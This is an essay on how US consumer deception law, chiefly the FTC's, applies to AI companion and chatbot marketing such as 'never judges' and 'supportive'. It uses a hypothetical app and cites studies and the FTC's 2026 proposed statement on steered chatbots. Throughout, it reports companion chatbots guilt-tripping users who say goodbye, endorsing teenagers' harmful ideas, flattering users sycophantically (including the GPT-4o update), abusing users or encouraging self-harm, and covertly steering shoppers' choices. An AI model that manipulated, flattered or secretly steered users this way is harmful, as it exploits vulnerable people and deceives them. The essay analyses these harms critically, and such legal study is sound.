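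The figure of 26% is right only if bad conversations are spread evenly among subscribers, and they probably aren't. Suppose that Larkspur judges people only when they admit to something shameful, and does so in a tenth of those conversations. Suppose also that one conversation in 100 contains such an admission, and that all the admissions come from a tenth of the subscribers, who each make 30 a year. The overall rate is still one in 1,000, or 300,000 judgemental conversations. But 900,000 subscribers never have one, while each of the other 100,000 has about a 96% chance of at least one in a year (1 − 0.9^30).

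The company could then accurately say that more than 90% of its subscribers have never felt judged. But "never judges" matters most to the people who confide in Larkspur. If the company aimed the slogan at them, the legal test would be how a reasonable member of that group understood it, so an average over all subscribers would be the wrong figure. Bad replies can also cluster, because one harsh reply can make another more likely, and some apps carry memories from one conversation to the next.

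The same arithmetic shows roughly how much testing the company needs. If the true failure rate is one in 1,000 and the developers run 300 test conversations, they have a 74% chance of finding nothing wrong. A common rule of thumb is that after *n* tests without a failure, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/*n*. The developers would therefore need about 3,000 conversations without a failure to support a claim of fewer than one failure in 1,000, and no number of tests could support a claim that the AI never fails.

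The choice of test conversations matters as much as the number. If the developers picked 3,000 at random, only about 30 would contain an admission, too few to measure accurately how Larkspur responds. They would do better to write a few thousand test conversations that each contain an admission.

A free trial isn't a good substitute for this testing. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) with Evolv, schools that had tried the scanners for at least 30 days before buying couldn't cancel their contracts, presumably because they had been able to see how well the scanners worked. But somebody who had 25 conversations with Larkspur in a free month would have about a 98% chance of seeing no judgemental ones, at the average rate, so she would learn very little about whether the slogan was true.

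### Studies of how companion apps behave

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) tested how six apps responded when a user said goodbye. A language model played the user for four exchanges, and then the researchers sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now". They collected 200 replies from each app and coded them for emotional manipulation.

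| App | Manipulative replies to a farewell |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.AI | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

Replika called itself "The AI companion who cares". Whether 62 manipulative replies out of 200 make that false depends on what the replies were like. Across the five apps that manipulated users, about a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, as in "You're leaving already?", which a caring friend might well say. Some of the other tactics are much harder to reconcile with caring. About 21% of the manipulative replies implied that the user's departure would hurt the chatbot, and 13% suggested that the user couldn't leave without its permission. Those shares combine all five apps, so a plaintiff suing over Replika would need the breakdown for Replika alone.

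Flourish, a wellness app, shows that a companion can let people leave without pressuring them. But by the rule of thumb above, 200 replies without manipulation support only a claim that fewer than about 1.5% of replies are manipulative. The study also used new accounts or fresh conversations, so it doesn't measure how any of the apps treats someone who has used it for a year.

Results vary so widely between apps that a finding about one may not hold for another. If Dana's lawyer cited Replika's 31% against Larkspur, Larkspur's makers could point to Flourish's zero, so the lawyer would have to test Larkspur itself.

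In *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, Clark (2025) presented ten therapy and companion bots with three fictional teenagers in distress. The teenagers proposed harmful or unwise ideas, such as dropping out of school. The bots endorsed 19 of the 60 proposals, and none opposed every proposal it received. Clark used a convenience sample of bots that were easy to reach, so the result isn't an estimate for companion apps in general.

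A chatbot that endorses a user's bad idea is being sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests. Such an endorsement is strong evidence against the claim that the chatbot is "safe", but weak evidence against the claim that it is "non-judgmental", because approving of everything is compatible with not judging anyone. "Supportive" is ambiguous, since a teenager whose chatbot encourages her to leave school may feel supported, while her parents would say that it had let her down.

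Researchers who score replies for judgement also have to decide whether judging someone other than the user counts. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, therapists reviewed a reply in which the chatbot Pi told a user whose girlfriend had reacted angrily that he deserved someone who respected him. One therapist called this "unfair to the girlfriend". Pi had judged the girlfriend, not the user. A company that advertises "never judges you" could reasonably exclude such replies from its count of judgemental replies, but one that advertises "non-judgmental" would have a weaker argument for doing so.

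Zhang, Li and colleagues gathered the largest collection of real conversations for *The Dark Side of AI Companionship* (2024). It consists of 35,390 excerpts and posts that 10,149 Replika users shared on Reddit between March 2017 and March 2023. The researchers classed 10,371 of these, or 29.3%, as involving harmful behaviour by the chatbot, including verbal abuse, harassment and encouragement of self-harm.

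The 29.3% figure doesn't measure the share of all Replika conversations that were harmful, because people tend to post the exchanges that surprised, pleased or upset them. The collection is still useful as evidence. If even a few of the excerpts were genuine and in context, a claim that Replika never abuses its users would be false. And because the posts were public, the company would find it difficult to argue that it couldn't have known about the problem.

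Surveys count people rather than conversations. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* summarises a survey of 3,466 American adolescents in which 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves. That figure is compatible with a low rate per conversation, because each person can have many conversations. A fault in one conversation in 1,000 can affect a quarter of subscribers in a year. The survey also relies on the teenagers' own accounts and covers chatbots in general, so it can't show that any particular company's description is false.

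OpenAI has published scores for how often its models comply with the Model Spec. These scores are unusual because OpenAI measured its models against its own description of them. A company could use such scores to support a modest claim, such as that its chatbot usually follows its published rules. The FTC would want to know how the company chose the test scenarios and whether they included the situations where the claim matters most to users.

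### When the model changes

These results apply only to the versions the researchers tested. *AI chatbots and youth suicide risk*, a review of this research, reports that chatbots now respond significantly better than earlier versions when a simulated young person says outright that they want to die. An old study can therefore make a current product look worse than it is, or better if an update has introduced a new fault.

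A company's own tests go out of date in the same way. The Workado order requires evidence that is sufficient in "quantity, quality, and timeliness". If Larkspur's developers tested the app in March and replaced its language model in June, the March tests would only weakly support a slogan still in the app store in July.

In February 2023, the maker of the AI companion app Replika abruptly removed its erotic roleplay feature, and users reported reactions similar to grief, according to research that De Freitas and colleagues cite. The company later restored the feature for people who had joined before that month. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* treats a companion's vulnerability to being discontinued as a potentially harmful trait, because people may become attached to something a company can withdraw at any time.

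A January 2023 advertisement for a romantic companion didn't become false when the company removed the romantic feature in February. The FTC would have a good deception case if the company had kept running the advertisement after the change, or had sold annual subscriptions in January while already planning it. Otherwise, a subscriber who had paid for a year would have to argue that the advertisement implied the companion would stay roughly the same. That seems reasonable to infer from an offer of a relationship, but companies usually reserve the right to change their products, and a court might think software buyers expect updates.

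The change also limits what the Replika studies can prove. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting posts in March 2023, so nearly all their evidence concerns Replika before the change. The 31% figure for manipulative farewells comes from a study published more than two years later. A plaintiff who used Replika in 2024 couldn't safely rely on either study without evidence about the version she used.

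The best-documented case of an update changing a chatbot's character is the one OpenAI released on 25 April 2025 for GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that the model praised almost anything they wrote, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The company later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened the signal that had been keeping sycophancy in check. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway. None of the tests it used to decide on the release specifically measured sycophancy.

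Under the Model Spec, OpenAI's models were already supposed to avoid sycophancy. Publishing that instruction wasn't deceptive merely because one update failed to follow it, especially as OpenAI withdrew the update so quickly. But if OpenAI had advertised that week that ChatGPT doesn't flatter its users, the claim would have been false. It would also have lacked a reasonable basis, because OpenAI hadn't tested for flattery in the version it was selling. The favourable trial wouldn't have provided that basis, since people often like flattery. Withdrawing the update would have made an FTC case less likely, but it wouldn't have supplied the evidence that OpenAI needed before the advertisement ran.

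## What users understand, what influences them and whether disclaimers help

Whether one shaming reply in 1,000 makes "never judges you" false depends on how people understand the slogan. Larkspur's makers may have meant only that the app usually avoids criticism, but a court would ask what the listing conveyed to readers. The company's intentions matter mainly when they hurt its case, because the FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it.

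"Net impression" is the legal term for the overall message a consumer takes from a statement in context, including the fine print. Courts have told the FTC to judge an advertisement by "the entire mosaic, rather than each tile separately". The FTC held that advertisements for the painkiller Anacin conveyed that the drug's superiority had been proved, even though they generally didn't use the word "established".

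Suppose Larkspur's slogan appears above a picture of a young woman crying over her phone at night, followed by a screenshot in which the app writes, "I'm here, whatever happened." A reader could easily conclude that the app is suitable for someone in a crisis, even though the page never mentions one. If that conclusion is false, being able to defend every sentence on the page doesn't help the company.

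### Surveys and the significant minority

The FTC can often work out an implied message by reading the advertisement. When it can't, it needs outside evidence, such as a survey, expert opinion or testimony from consumers. It once dismissed a complaint about unmarked craft goods sold in Alaska because its lawyers hadn't shown that buyers assumed Alaskan natives had made them by hand. The FTC could establish that "never judges you" is a claim about judging without a survey, but it might well need one to establish the unstated message about crises.

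A useful survey would show the listing to, say, 300 people who are thinking of getting a companion app, and ask them what it tells them. Another 300 would see the same listing without the slogan and the picture, because some people will assume that any app in the store is fit for a crisis. If 34% of the first group and 14% of the second took away the message about crises, the slogan and picture would account for 20 percentage points. (These numbers are invented.)

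Misleading a significant minority of reasonable consumers is enough, but the FTC's 1983 letter attaches no percentage to "significant". A 1973 federal appeals court decision gives a rough idea. Firestone had advertised "The Safe Tire", and the FTC found that this conveyed that its tyres were free of defects. The court upheld the finding and remarked that it would be hard to overturn if the advertisement had misled 10 or 15% of buyers. The FTC has since limited the test to reasonable consumers, so 20 points wouldn't guarantee a win against Larkspur, but its lawyers would have good reason to worry.

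### Children, lonely people and people in distress

The test depends on which group a seller targets, so the same word can be harmless in one listing and misleading in another. An adult will probably take the description of an app as a "friend" loosely, but a ten-year-old may take it literally. In a toy advertising case, the FTC adopted a finding that children lack the experience to suspect that a seller is exaggerating.

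The FTC gives children, the elderly and the terminally ill as examples, and whether another group qualifies depends on the facts. There is a good case for including lonely people when the product is a companion app. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026) cites research in which users reported downloading such apps to combat loneliness. Companies may also collect evidence of their users' vulnerability themselves. Rauh and colleagues found that Replika gave new users a lengthy survey about their desires and mental health. A company that does this would struggle to argue that it wrote its listing for the average consumer.

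The argument is harder to make about a general-purpose chatbot. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI in the previous year for company, social contact or emotional support. Most of them had used general-purpose systems such as ChatGPT rather than companion apps. Many vulnerable people therefore read descriptions that the company wrote for everybody. A plaintiff would have to show that a particular claim was directed at vulnerable users or mainly affected them, or argue that these users make up a significant minority of the general audience.

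People can find a promise more believable when they need what it offers. The FTC reasoned this way about a weight-loss product whose promise of results without dieting appealed most to people who dreaded dieting. In another case, it alleged that a company exploited seriously ill people's hopes by selling them trips for an "operation" that didn't exist, which could lead them to give up conventional treatment. Similarly, someone ashamed of her drinking may take "who never judges" to mean she can safely tell Larkspur about it, and may put off telling a doctor.

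The group's interpretation must still be reasonable. A lonely man would have no case if he inferred from "friend" that Larkspur's staff would visit him at home. The rule can also help a company, since the FTC judges advertisements to doctors by what doctors know. The maker of an app for experienced role-players, who write their own villains and expect insults from them, could make the same argument.

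### Whether "supportive" made a difference

The FTC presumes that express claims are material, on the theory that businesses advertise only what they think buyers care about. It also presumes that health and safety claims are material because these subjects matter so much to consumers, and it has demanded "scrupulous accuracy" in safety claims. Consumers also care about a product's basic purpose. In a case about air conditioners, a judge called cooling on hot, humid days the product's reason for existing. Support is similarly central to a companion app.

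The company may rebut these presumptions, and a plaintiff in a private suit may not benefit from them. In either case, it helps to know how one could show that the word "supportive" had an effect.

The best evidence of what influences downloads is probably in the company's own data. App stores let developers show different versions of a listing to different visitors and compare the results. If Larkspur's makers tested the listing with and without "supportive" and kept the word because downloads rose from 5% of visitors to 6%, their test would show that the word influenced downloads, as the plaintiff claims.

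For subscriptions, the FTC accepts evidence that a product with the advertised feature costs more than an otherwise comparable one without it. Larkspur costs ten dollars a month, and a plain chatbot built on the same model might cost nothing. The company would reply that subscribers are also paying for the voice, the memory and the pictures. A survey of subscribers, or the company's records of what people wrote when they cancelled, could help separate these reasons for paying.

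A false assurance that led Dana to disclose her drinking may be material even if she would have subscribed anyway, because materiality also covers conduct other than purchases. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for fitting an oil filter, which could only affect what owners did with a car they already had.

Interviews suggest that people confide more when they don't expect judgement. In *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025), people who used general chatbots for their mental health often called the conversations "nonjudgmental". They tended to be comfortable disclosing what they would tell a therapist, often without considering the risks. *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) found that a chatbot's apparent empathy led some participants to expect stronger privacy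 and security. A company that advertises support may therefore be implying confidentiality, which a survey could also test.

These interviewees described how chatbots seemed to them when they used them, and nobody asked how the store listing had affected that impression. Dana's lawyer would need evidence more specific to Dana's case, such as testimony that she remembered the slogan, or a message in which she wrote, "You said you don't judge."

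Larkspur could also point to its low price. The FTC looks closely before it brings a deception case over a product that is cheap, frequently bought and easy for consumers to evaluate, because a seller who wants repeat customers has little reason to lie. Larkspur's app is cheap at ten dollars, but subscribers can't easily evaluate in advance how it will respond when they confess something to it.

### What experiments have measured

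*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment closest to a test of advertising. The researchers randomly assigned 470 American adults to watch either no video or a video, less than five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale how much they thought such models had each of 40 mental capacities.

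The companion video raised the average rating for emotional capacities to 2.15, compared with 1.62 in the other groups, and for cognitive capacities to 5.00, compared with 4.47. The overall effect persisted when the researchers excluded the five capacities the video mentioned. Viewers had drawn conclusions beyond what they heard, as consumers do with an implied claim.

A rating of 2.15 out of 7 is still low, so the average viewer mostly rejected the idea that these systems have emotions. But the number of people a claim misleads matters in deception law, and an average can hide that. A rise of half a point could mean that everyone's rating rose slightly, or that one person in ten gave a rating five points higher and the rest didn't change theirs. A lawyer would want to know how many viewers changed their ratings, and by how much.

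The companion video didn't make people more trusting. Its viewers rated their trust in the models' output at 4.31, compared with 4.77 among those who saw the tool video. In a follow-up with 604 people, Chen and colleagues measured reliance by how often participants gave the same answer as a fictitious AI to factual questions. Participants did so about 77% of the time after the companion video and 76% with no video, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. In an older experiment, *Changing human's impression of empathy from agent by verbalizing agent's position* (2024), telling people beforehand about their relationship with an artificial agent changed how capable of empathy they thought it was, but not how much they trusted it.

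A defendant could cite both experiments as evidence that calling a chatbot a companion doesn't make people depend on it. But quiz questions are a poor measure of the reliance at issue here, because a user may doubt a companion's knowledge of geography and still tell it about her drinking.

Kirk and colleagues came closer to studying that kind of reliance, though they varied how the AI behaved, not how it was described. In the larger of their two randomised trials, 2,028 participants each talked to an assigned version of the language model Llama for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Some versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own, while others were cold and formal. The researchers also assigned people to discuss either personal matters or British politics. The differences below are in points on scales from 0 to 100.

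| Outcome | Warm versions compared with cold ones | Personal topics compared with political ones |
|---|---|---|
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | +3.5 |
| Comfort with sharing personal information | +2.5 | +6.7 |
| Reliance, such as wanting to discuss problems with the AI | +2.7 | +8.6 |

The warm versions also made people about six points sadder when conversations ended. They had small effects on disclosure and reliance, but the choice of topic had a much larger effect on both. This suggests that inviting people to bring their troubles, as a listing for a "supportive friend" does, may matter more than how warmly the app then talks to them.

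The appeal of the warm versions also faded. People found them 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session but only four points more by the twentieth, while sadness at parting grew. A subscriber's first week may therefore lead her to overestimate how much she will enjoy the app later.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports another four-week trial, in which 981 people were assigned to use a chatbot through text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The trial detected no significant effects of these assignments on loneliness, socialising, emotional dependence or problematic use, though people sometimes cite it as proof that human-like chatbots make their users lonely. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes,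 but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more. The trial didn't test different descriptions of the chatbot, so it provides little evidence for either side in a deception case.

*The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) has the same problem of cause and effect. It found that the link between using chatbots for companionship and lower well-being was stronger among people who disclosed more. Disclosure might do harm, or people who are already struggling might have more to disclose.

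### Fine print and false headlines

Companies usually respond to these risks with a notice. Under the FTC's general rule, accurate information further down may not correct a false headline, because reasonable people may read only the headline. A seller that first contacts a buyer through a deceptive claim may also have broken the law, even if the buyer learns the facts before paying. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* requires qualifying information to be prominent and unambiguous enough to overcome the misleading impression.

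A seller's other conduct can also cancel a notice. In one case, a car dealer's customers had signed contracts stating that they didn't have to buy credit insurance. The FTC held that the contracts were no defence, because salespeople had sometimes deceived customers into ignoring the warning. A companion app could do the same in conversation, for example if Larkspur shows a notice that it isn't a therapist and then tells Dana, "You don't need a therapist, you have me."

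Some precedents also support companies that rely on disclaimers. The FTC once excused a possibly misleading headline about a contest because nobody could enter without reading the text, which cleared up the confusion. When the FTC decided that no wording could ever correct the slogan "Instant Tax Refund", an appeals court reversed that decision. A company can therefore argue that a notice becomes part of the net impression if it appears repeatedly and users can't avoid it. Some state laws already require repeated reminders that a chatbot isn't human.

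It is unclear whether disclaimers work on chatbot users. Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, showed 52 people short passages of advice with a disclaimer in small type, in bold, in a banner or not at all. The placement made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. But those who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, against 3.40 for the bold one, so the question can't have measured much. One participant commented that they felt more confident in the information because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. If many people react like that, saying that an AI "can make mistakes" could make it seem more honest.

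Knowing about an influence doesn't necessarily remove it, either. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), a GPT-4 shopping assistant subtly pushed people towards one of two products in a hypothetical purchase. About 36% would have chosen differently had it pushed the other way. The effect was weaker but still significant among the 61% who noticed the steering. A clear warning in advance might work better than noticing it unprompted.

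### Four common notices

"Can make mistakes" is a warning about accuracy. It would help a company whose chatbot gave somebody the wrong opening hours. A reader wouldn't normally take it to mean that the app might call her weak, because people don't usually describe cruelty as a mistake.

The disclaimer "not a therapist" corrects a belief about qualifications. This helps the company because reading "supportive" as an offer of treatment becomes less reasonable. But Larkspur promised a friend, and people expect even friends with no qualifications not to humiliate them.

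The disclaimer "AI, not a person" may even give some users a reason to believe Larkspur's slogan that the app never judges. *The Rise of AI Companions* suggests that users may be comfortable disclosing sensitive things to chatbots because they feel anonymous and free from social judgement. One participant in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* connected feeling less self-conscious to the chatbot's lack of "genuine empathy".

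The rest of the app may also weaken this notice's effect. In November 2025, Rauh and colleagues followed a script through Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi, from sign-up to cancelling a paid subscription, and two researchers independently annotated each app. They recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation, including 61 that implied emotions or other internal states. When they told Nomi's character that they were leaving, it wrote that it would "miss you deeply". Rauh and colleagues doubt that a one-off AI warning is enough for products designed for long, frequent and intimate use. Their concern is reasonable, but they didn't test it, since they examined the apps' design and not what users believed.

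The last kind of notice is a clause in the terms of service. Rauh and colleagues found that the terms of all five apps implied that users were solely responsible for how the service functioned, including the model's outputs and their own safety. Four also stated that changes would apply immediately and without notice.

Such a clause is about the weakest defense against a deception charge. It assigns blame without explaining how the app behaves, few users will have read it, and the FTC never agreed to it. It might still hinder a private suit, particularly if the same terms require arbitration. But it could also backfire if the company advertises a "safe" friend while its terms make users responsible for their own safety, because a plaintiff could contrast the two statements.

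### Larkspur with and without a notice

Suppose first that Larkspur has no disclaimer. Dana reads in its listing that it is "a safe, supportive friend who never judges", subscribes, and a month later writes about her drinking. The promise not to judge is express and concerns the main thing she is paying for, and the listing was aimed at people like her. The FTC would have little trouble showing what the promise meant to users or that it was material. The dispute would be over whether the promise was puffery and whether it was false or unsupported.

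Now suppose that after downloading the app she sees a box: "Larkspur is an AI and can make mistakes. It is not a therapist." She taps "Continue". The box would hurt her case if she alleged that she thought a human counsellor was replying, or that she relied on the app's advice about alcohol withdrawal. It would have almost no effect on the claim about judging, because she could believe the disclaimer and still expect not to be shamed. The box also appeared only after the slogan had persuaded her to download the app.

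To have a chance of working, a notice would have to address the promise itself: "Larkspur sometimes criticises people, most often when they talk about something they're ashamed of." The company would have to print it beside the slogan, in type of a similar size, and show it again when a user raised such a subject. It could then repeat the survey with the notice and count how many people still believed that the app wouldn't shame them. If hardly anybody did, the company would have a strong defence. But the listing would contradict itself, and some readers would probably still believe the slogan, so it would be easier to delete "who never judges".

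## The FTC's 2026 proposal on whether "helpful" promises accuracy

Larkspur's slogan is an express promise about kindness. The makers of general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude mostly promise more broadly that the product will help with whatever the customer wants to do. In a proposed policy statement published on 1 July 2026, the FTC argued that such marketing carries an implied promise of accuracy. It therefore considers that a company is probably deceiving its customers if it secretly trains its chatbot to put another aim ahead of accuracy.

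In a policy statement, the FTC tells companies how it reads the law and what it may sue over, but the statement creates no new duties and doesn't bind courts. According to the FTC, its commissioners voted 2–0 to seek comments, and the comment period closed on 31 July. They don't appear to have adopted or changed the statement since then. Free Press' *The FTC Has Joined the Trump Administration's War on Racial Justice*, published after the agency's separate August statement on discrimination, still calls the July document a proposal.

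### From marketing to deception

The law firm Steptoe's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy Under State AI Laws* sets out the argument, which has four steps:

1. AI companies market their systems as tools for solving problems. In doing so they represent, openly or by implication, that the systems give the best output the technology allows.
2. Consumers believe this. The FTC cites one developer's finding that people accept outputs without checking them more than 90% of the time, and concludes that they expect accuracy unless the company tells them otherwise.
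3. A company steers its system towards some other objective without telling them. The FTC's example is a developer that secretly trains a model to distort factual answers, "to correct what the developer believes are 'historical injustices' in the facts".
4. The company has then misled its customers, whether it acted out of political conviction, fear of bad publicity or a duty to obey state law.

Hallucinations, the false statements that language models produce by mistake, don't count as steering because nobody chose them. Sayyed (2026), in *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, points to a footnote that also exempts cybersecurity limits and refusals to produce content that the Constitution doesn't protect. The FTC concedes that AI systems usually pursue several objectives at once and that doing so "will often be consistent with consumers' reasonable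 expectations".

The agency's earlier AI cases, such as those against Workado and DoNotPay, were about what a product could do, while this theory is about what the developer trained it to aim at. That makes the implied promise a kind of character claim, which an accuracy test couldn't settle. Two chatbots might give the same wrong answer, one because its training data was poor and the other because its developer wanted that answer, and only the second developer would have deceived anyone. As with any stated aim, the FTC would need internal records to tell them apart.

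### The executive orders and Missouri's letters

The proposal responds to Executive Order 14365, in which President Trump directed the FTC on 11 December 2025 to explain how Section 5 applies to AI models, and in particular how it might conflict with state laws that require changes to accurate outputs (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *FTC Proposes Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Ideological Manipulation* (2026)). The FTC's main example of such a law is Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act. On the agency's reading, the Act makes companies avoid outputs that could lead to disparate impacts, which disadvantage one group more than others even if nobody intended it. Rozen and Godoy (2026) reported in *US FTC says AI bias safeguards may run afoul of consumer law* that a company that trains its chatbot not to discriminate may therefore be breaking federal law.

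An earlier order, from July 2025, had restricted which AI models the federal government buys. It listed ideas the administration objected to, including "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism".

In the same month, Missouri's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, tried a similar theory. He wrote to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta after several chatbots reportedly put Trump last when asked to rank the five most recent presidents on antisemitism. Bailey suggested that the answers might be a deceptive practice under Missouri's consumer law, and demanded internal records about how the companies shaped them. But there is no authoritative ranking of presidents on antisemitism, so he would have struggled to show that the chatbots were wrong.

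The FTC also claims that federal law overrides a state law like Colorado's wherever the two conflict. This is the weakest part of the proposal. The FTC accepts that a prominent disclosure can change what consumers expect, so a company could obey Colorado's law and tell its users that it does. Sayyed, who ran the FTC's policy planning office from 2018 to 2021, concludes that there is no conflict. He adds that a binding national rule would need a formal rulemaking, and that since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges interpret statutes like Section 5 without deferring to the agency.

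### A defect the buyer can't see

The case for the proposal is easier to see without the politics. Somebody who reads one fluent answer can't tell that the developer trained the model to favour a party, a product or a government, just as a used-car buyer can't tell that the seller has wound back the odometer. Hidden steering can change what people choose, as it did in the shopping experiment by Werner and colleagues. If a company sells a steered chatbot as neutral, the hidden slant is a kind of defect that consumer law has long dealt with.

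In *Regarding the Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy* (2026), the think tank Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD) wants chatbots to disclose when an answer leans heavily on the state media of countries such as Russia or China. FDD compares this to paid endorsements, where the FTC already expects people who recommend a product to disclose a hidden connection to its seller. It cites research in which people clicked on a source in an AI search summary only 1% of the time, so few would discover the reliance on state media themselves.

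FDD's example doesn't fit the FTC's theory very well. State media mostly gets into a model's answers because there is a lot of it online and it is free to read. The developer hasn't chosen to promote it, and the FTC's theory covers only deliberate steering. A developer that knew about the problem and still advertised reliable answers would face more legal risk, but under ordinary deception law rather than the FTC's theory.

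Even Sayyed, who criticises most of the proposal, accepts its central idea. He thinks people who rely on AI for important decisions deserve to know if its makers designed it to pursue aims materially different from those users would expect.

### What the FTC hasn't shown

Three advocacy groups filed the longest critical comment, *Comments of Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier* (2026). They observe that the FTC cites no surveys, studies of what consumers understand, or complaints, although it requires advertisers to have evidence for their claims. According to Sayyed, the main evidence that any company secretly distorts facts is a single news story about an Anthropic employee's remarks.

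The 90% figure is some evidence that people rely on chatbots, but not of what they believe about the training. Someone might accept every answer without checking it and still assume that the company balances accuracy against safety, the law and good manners.

The marketing that the FTC quotes also varies. Sayyed dismisses "Meet your thinking partner" and "Like an expert in your pocket" as puffery. xAI sells its chatbot Grok as a "truth-seeking AI companion for unfiltered answers", while Anthropic advertises that it trained Claude to be "safe, accurate, and secure". As the three groups argue, those are different promises, and customers may choose between the products because of the difference. Liability for deception normally depends on what a particular seller conveyed to its own customers, so it is hard to see how the FTC could hold the whole industry to one promise.

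Larkspur's makers can end their exposure by deleting the slogan. But a company would have to rebuild its model or publish a disclaimer if the FTC has derived an implied promise partly from its competitors' advertisements.

The FTC could reasonably answer that a policy statement isn't a lawsuit, and that it will commission surveys when it sues. Until then, the proposal is little more than a prediction about what those surveys would find.

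### Accurate compared with what?

"Steering" suggests that the model was heading somewhere else before the developer intervened. The law firm ZwillGen's *Truth Isn't a Factory Setting* (2026) objects that this misunderstands how companies build AI systems. Developers have to teach a language model even to answer questions and take turns in a conversation, and often use people's ratings to decide which replies it should prefer. Every chatbot on the market is a product of such choices, so there is no unsteered version to compare it with.

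This objection doesn't apply to plain factual errors. People can tell that a chatbot has given the wrong year for a battle without an unsteered model to compare it with, and if the developer trained it to make that mistake, the FTC has a good case. The lack of a baseline matters when people disagree about the answer itself, as they do about a marriage or the fairness of a tax. Sayyed would limit the theory to things somebody can verify, such as whether the system consulted the sources it named or followed a rule the company had announced.

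Correcting for bias is a harder case. In *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws*, the National Consumer Law Center rejects the premise that such corrections make a system less accurate. Suppose a bank trains a model on ten years of decisions by loan officers who turned away reliable borrowers from one part of town. The model might match the officers' decisions very closely but predict repayment badly. Correcting it would move it away from those decisions and improve its predictions, which are presumably what the bank wants. But adjusting a good predictor until every district had the same approval rate might well make it less accurate. Whether a correction distorts the facts depends on the system, and a general presumption in either direction will often be wrong.

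### Editorial judgement

The free speech defence from *Garcia* is stronger against the FTC's proposal, because here a government agency would be deciding which answers are slanted.

The critics rely on two Supreme Court decisions. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Court struck down a California law against selling violent video games to minors, giving games full constitutional protection even though what appears on the screen depends on the player. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Court treated social media platforms' choices about which posts to show as expression, and wrote that the government has no business trying to "un-bias" private speech. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation ask what people would think if an agency told newspapers to print a prominent disclaimer whenever they put ideology ahead of accuracy.

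Neither decision settles the matter. *Moody* didn't decide whether training an AI model is an editorial choice. The newspaper comparison also leaves out how a newspaper advertises itself. If a newspaper promised its subscribers that no advertiser ever saw a story before publication, and then let advertisers edit the stories, a regulator could prove deception without judging the journalism. In *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled against Colorado's limits on what counsellors may say to clients. Sayyed notes that the Court still counted fraud among the traditional categories of speech that governments may regulate more freely.

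The proposal is more vulnerable because it is one-sided. Its examples of bad steering are "equity", "historical injustices" and "left-wing ideology", while it exempts the cybersecurity limits and some refusals. Sayyed points out that a user who runs into an undisclosed safety rule has also failed to get what she asked for. The FTC therefore needs some evidence that consumers expect one kind of steering and not the other. Without it, a court might well conclude that the agency was punishing a viewpoint. The three groups add that a future commission could use the same theory against a chatbot's answers on vaccines or climate science.

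The disclaimer raises its own constitutional problem. The government can generally make a seller disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information". A company could state as a fact that it trained its model to avoid stereotypes, but a statement that it had put ideology ahead of accuracy would be closer to an admission of wrongdoing worded by the government.

### Refusals, tact and flattery

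Developers use character training to give a model its manner and values. Taken literally, the FTC's theory covers nearly all of this training, because declining a request, softening bad news or following a behaviour document each puts some other aim ahead of the plainest answer.

Refusals are the easiest to defend. If Dana asks a chatbot how to hide her drinking from her doctor and it says it won't help, it hasn't misled her, because she knows it is refusing. A chatbot that pretended not to know, or gave her deliberately useless advice, would leave her with a false belief. Askell and colleagues make a similar distinction in Claude's constitution, where they tell the model not to pass off a watered-down answer as its best effort. Openness gives the FTC a more principled reason to exempt refusals than their subject matter does.

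Now suppose Dana types in the results of a liver test, and they are bad. A reply that says so gently, and tells her to see a doctor this week, changes only the manner of the answer. Telling her the results are nothing to worry about, because the developer wanted users to stay cheerful, would change its content. Most people would expect the gentle reply from a "supportive friend" and be horrified by the false one. Many cases fall in between, such as an accurate reply that leaves out the survival odds until she asks, and the FTC would need to know what users expect.

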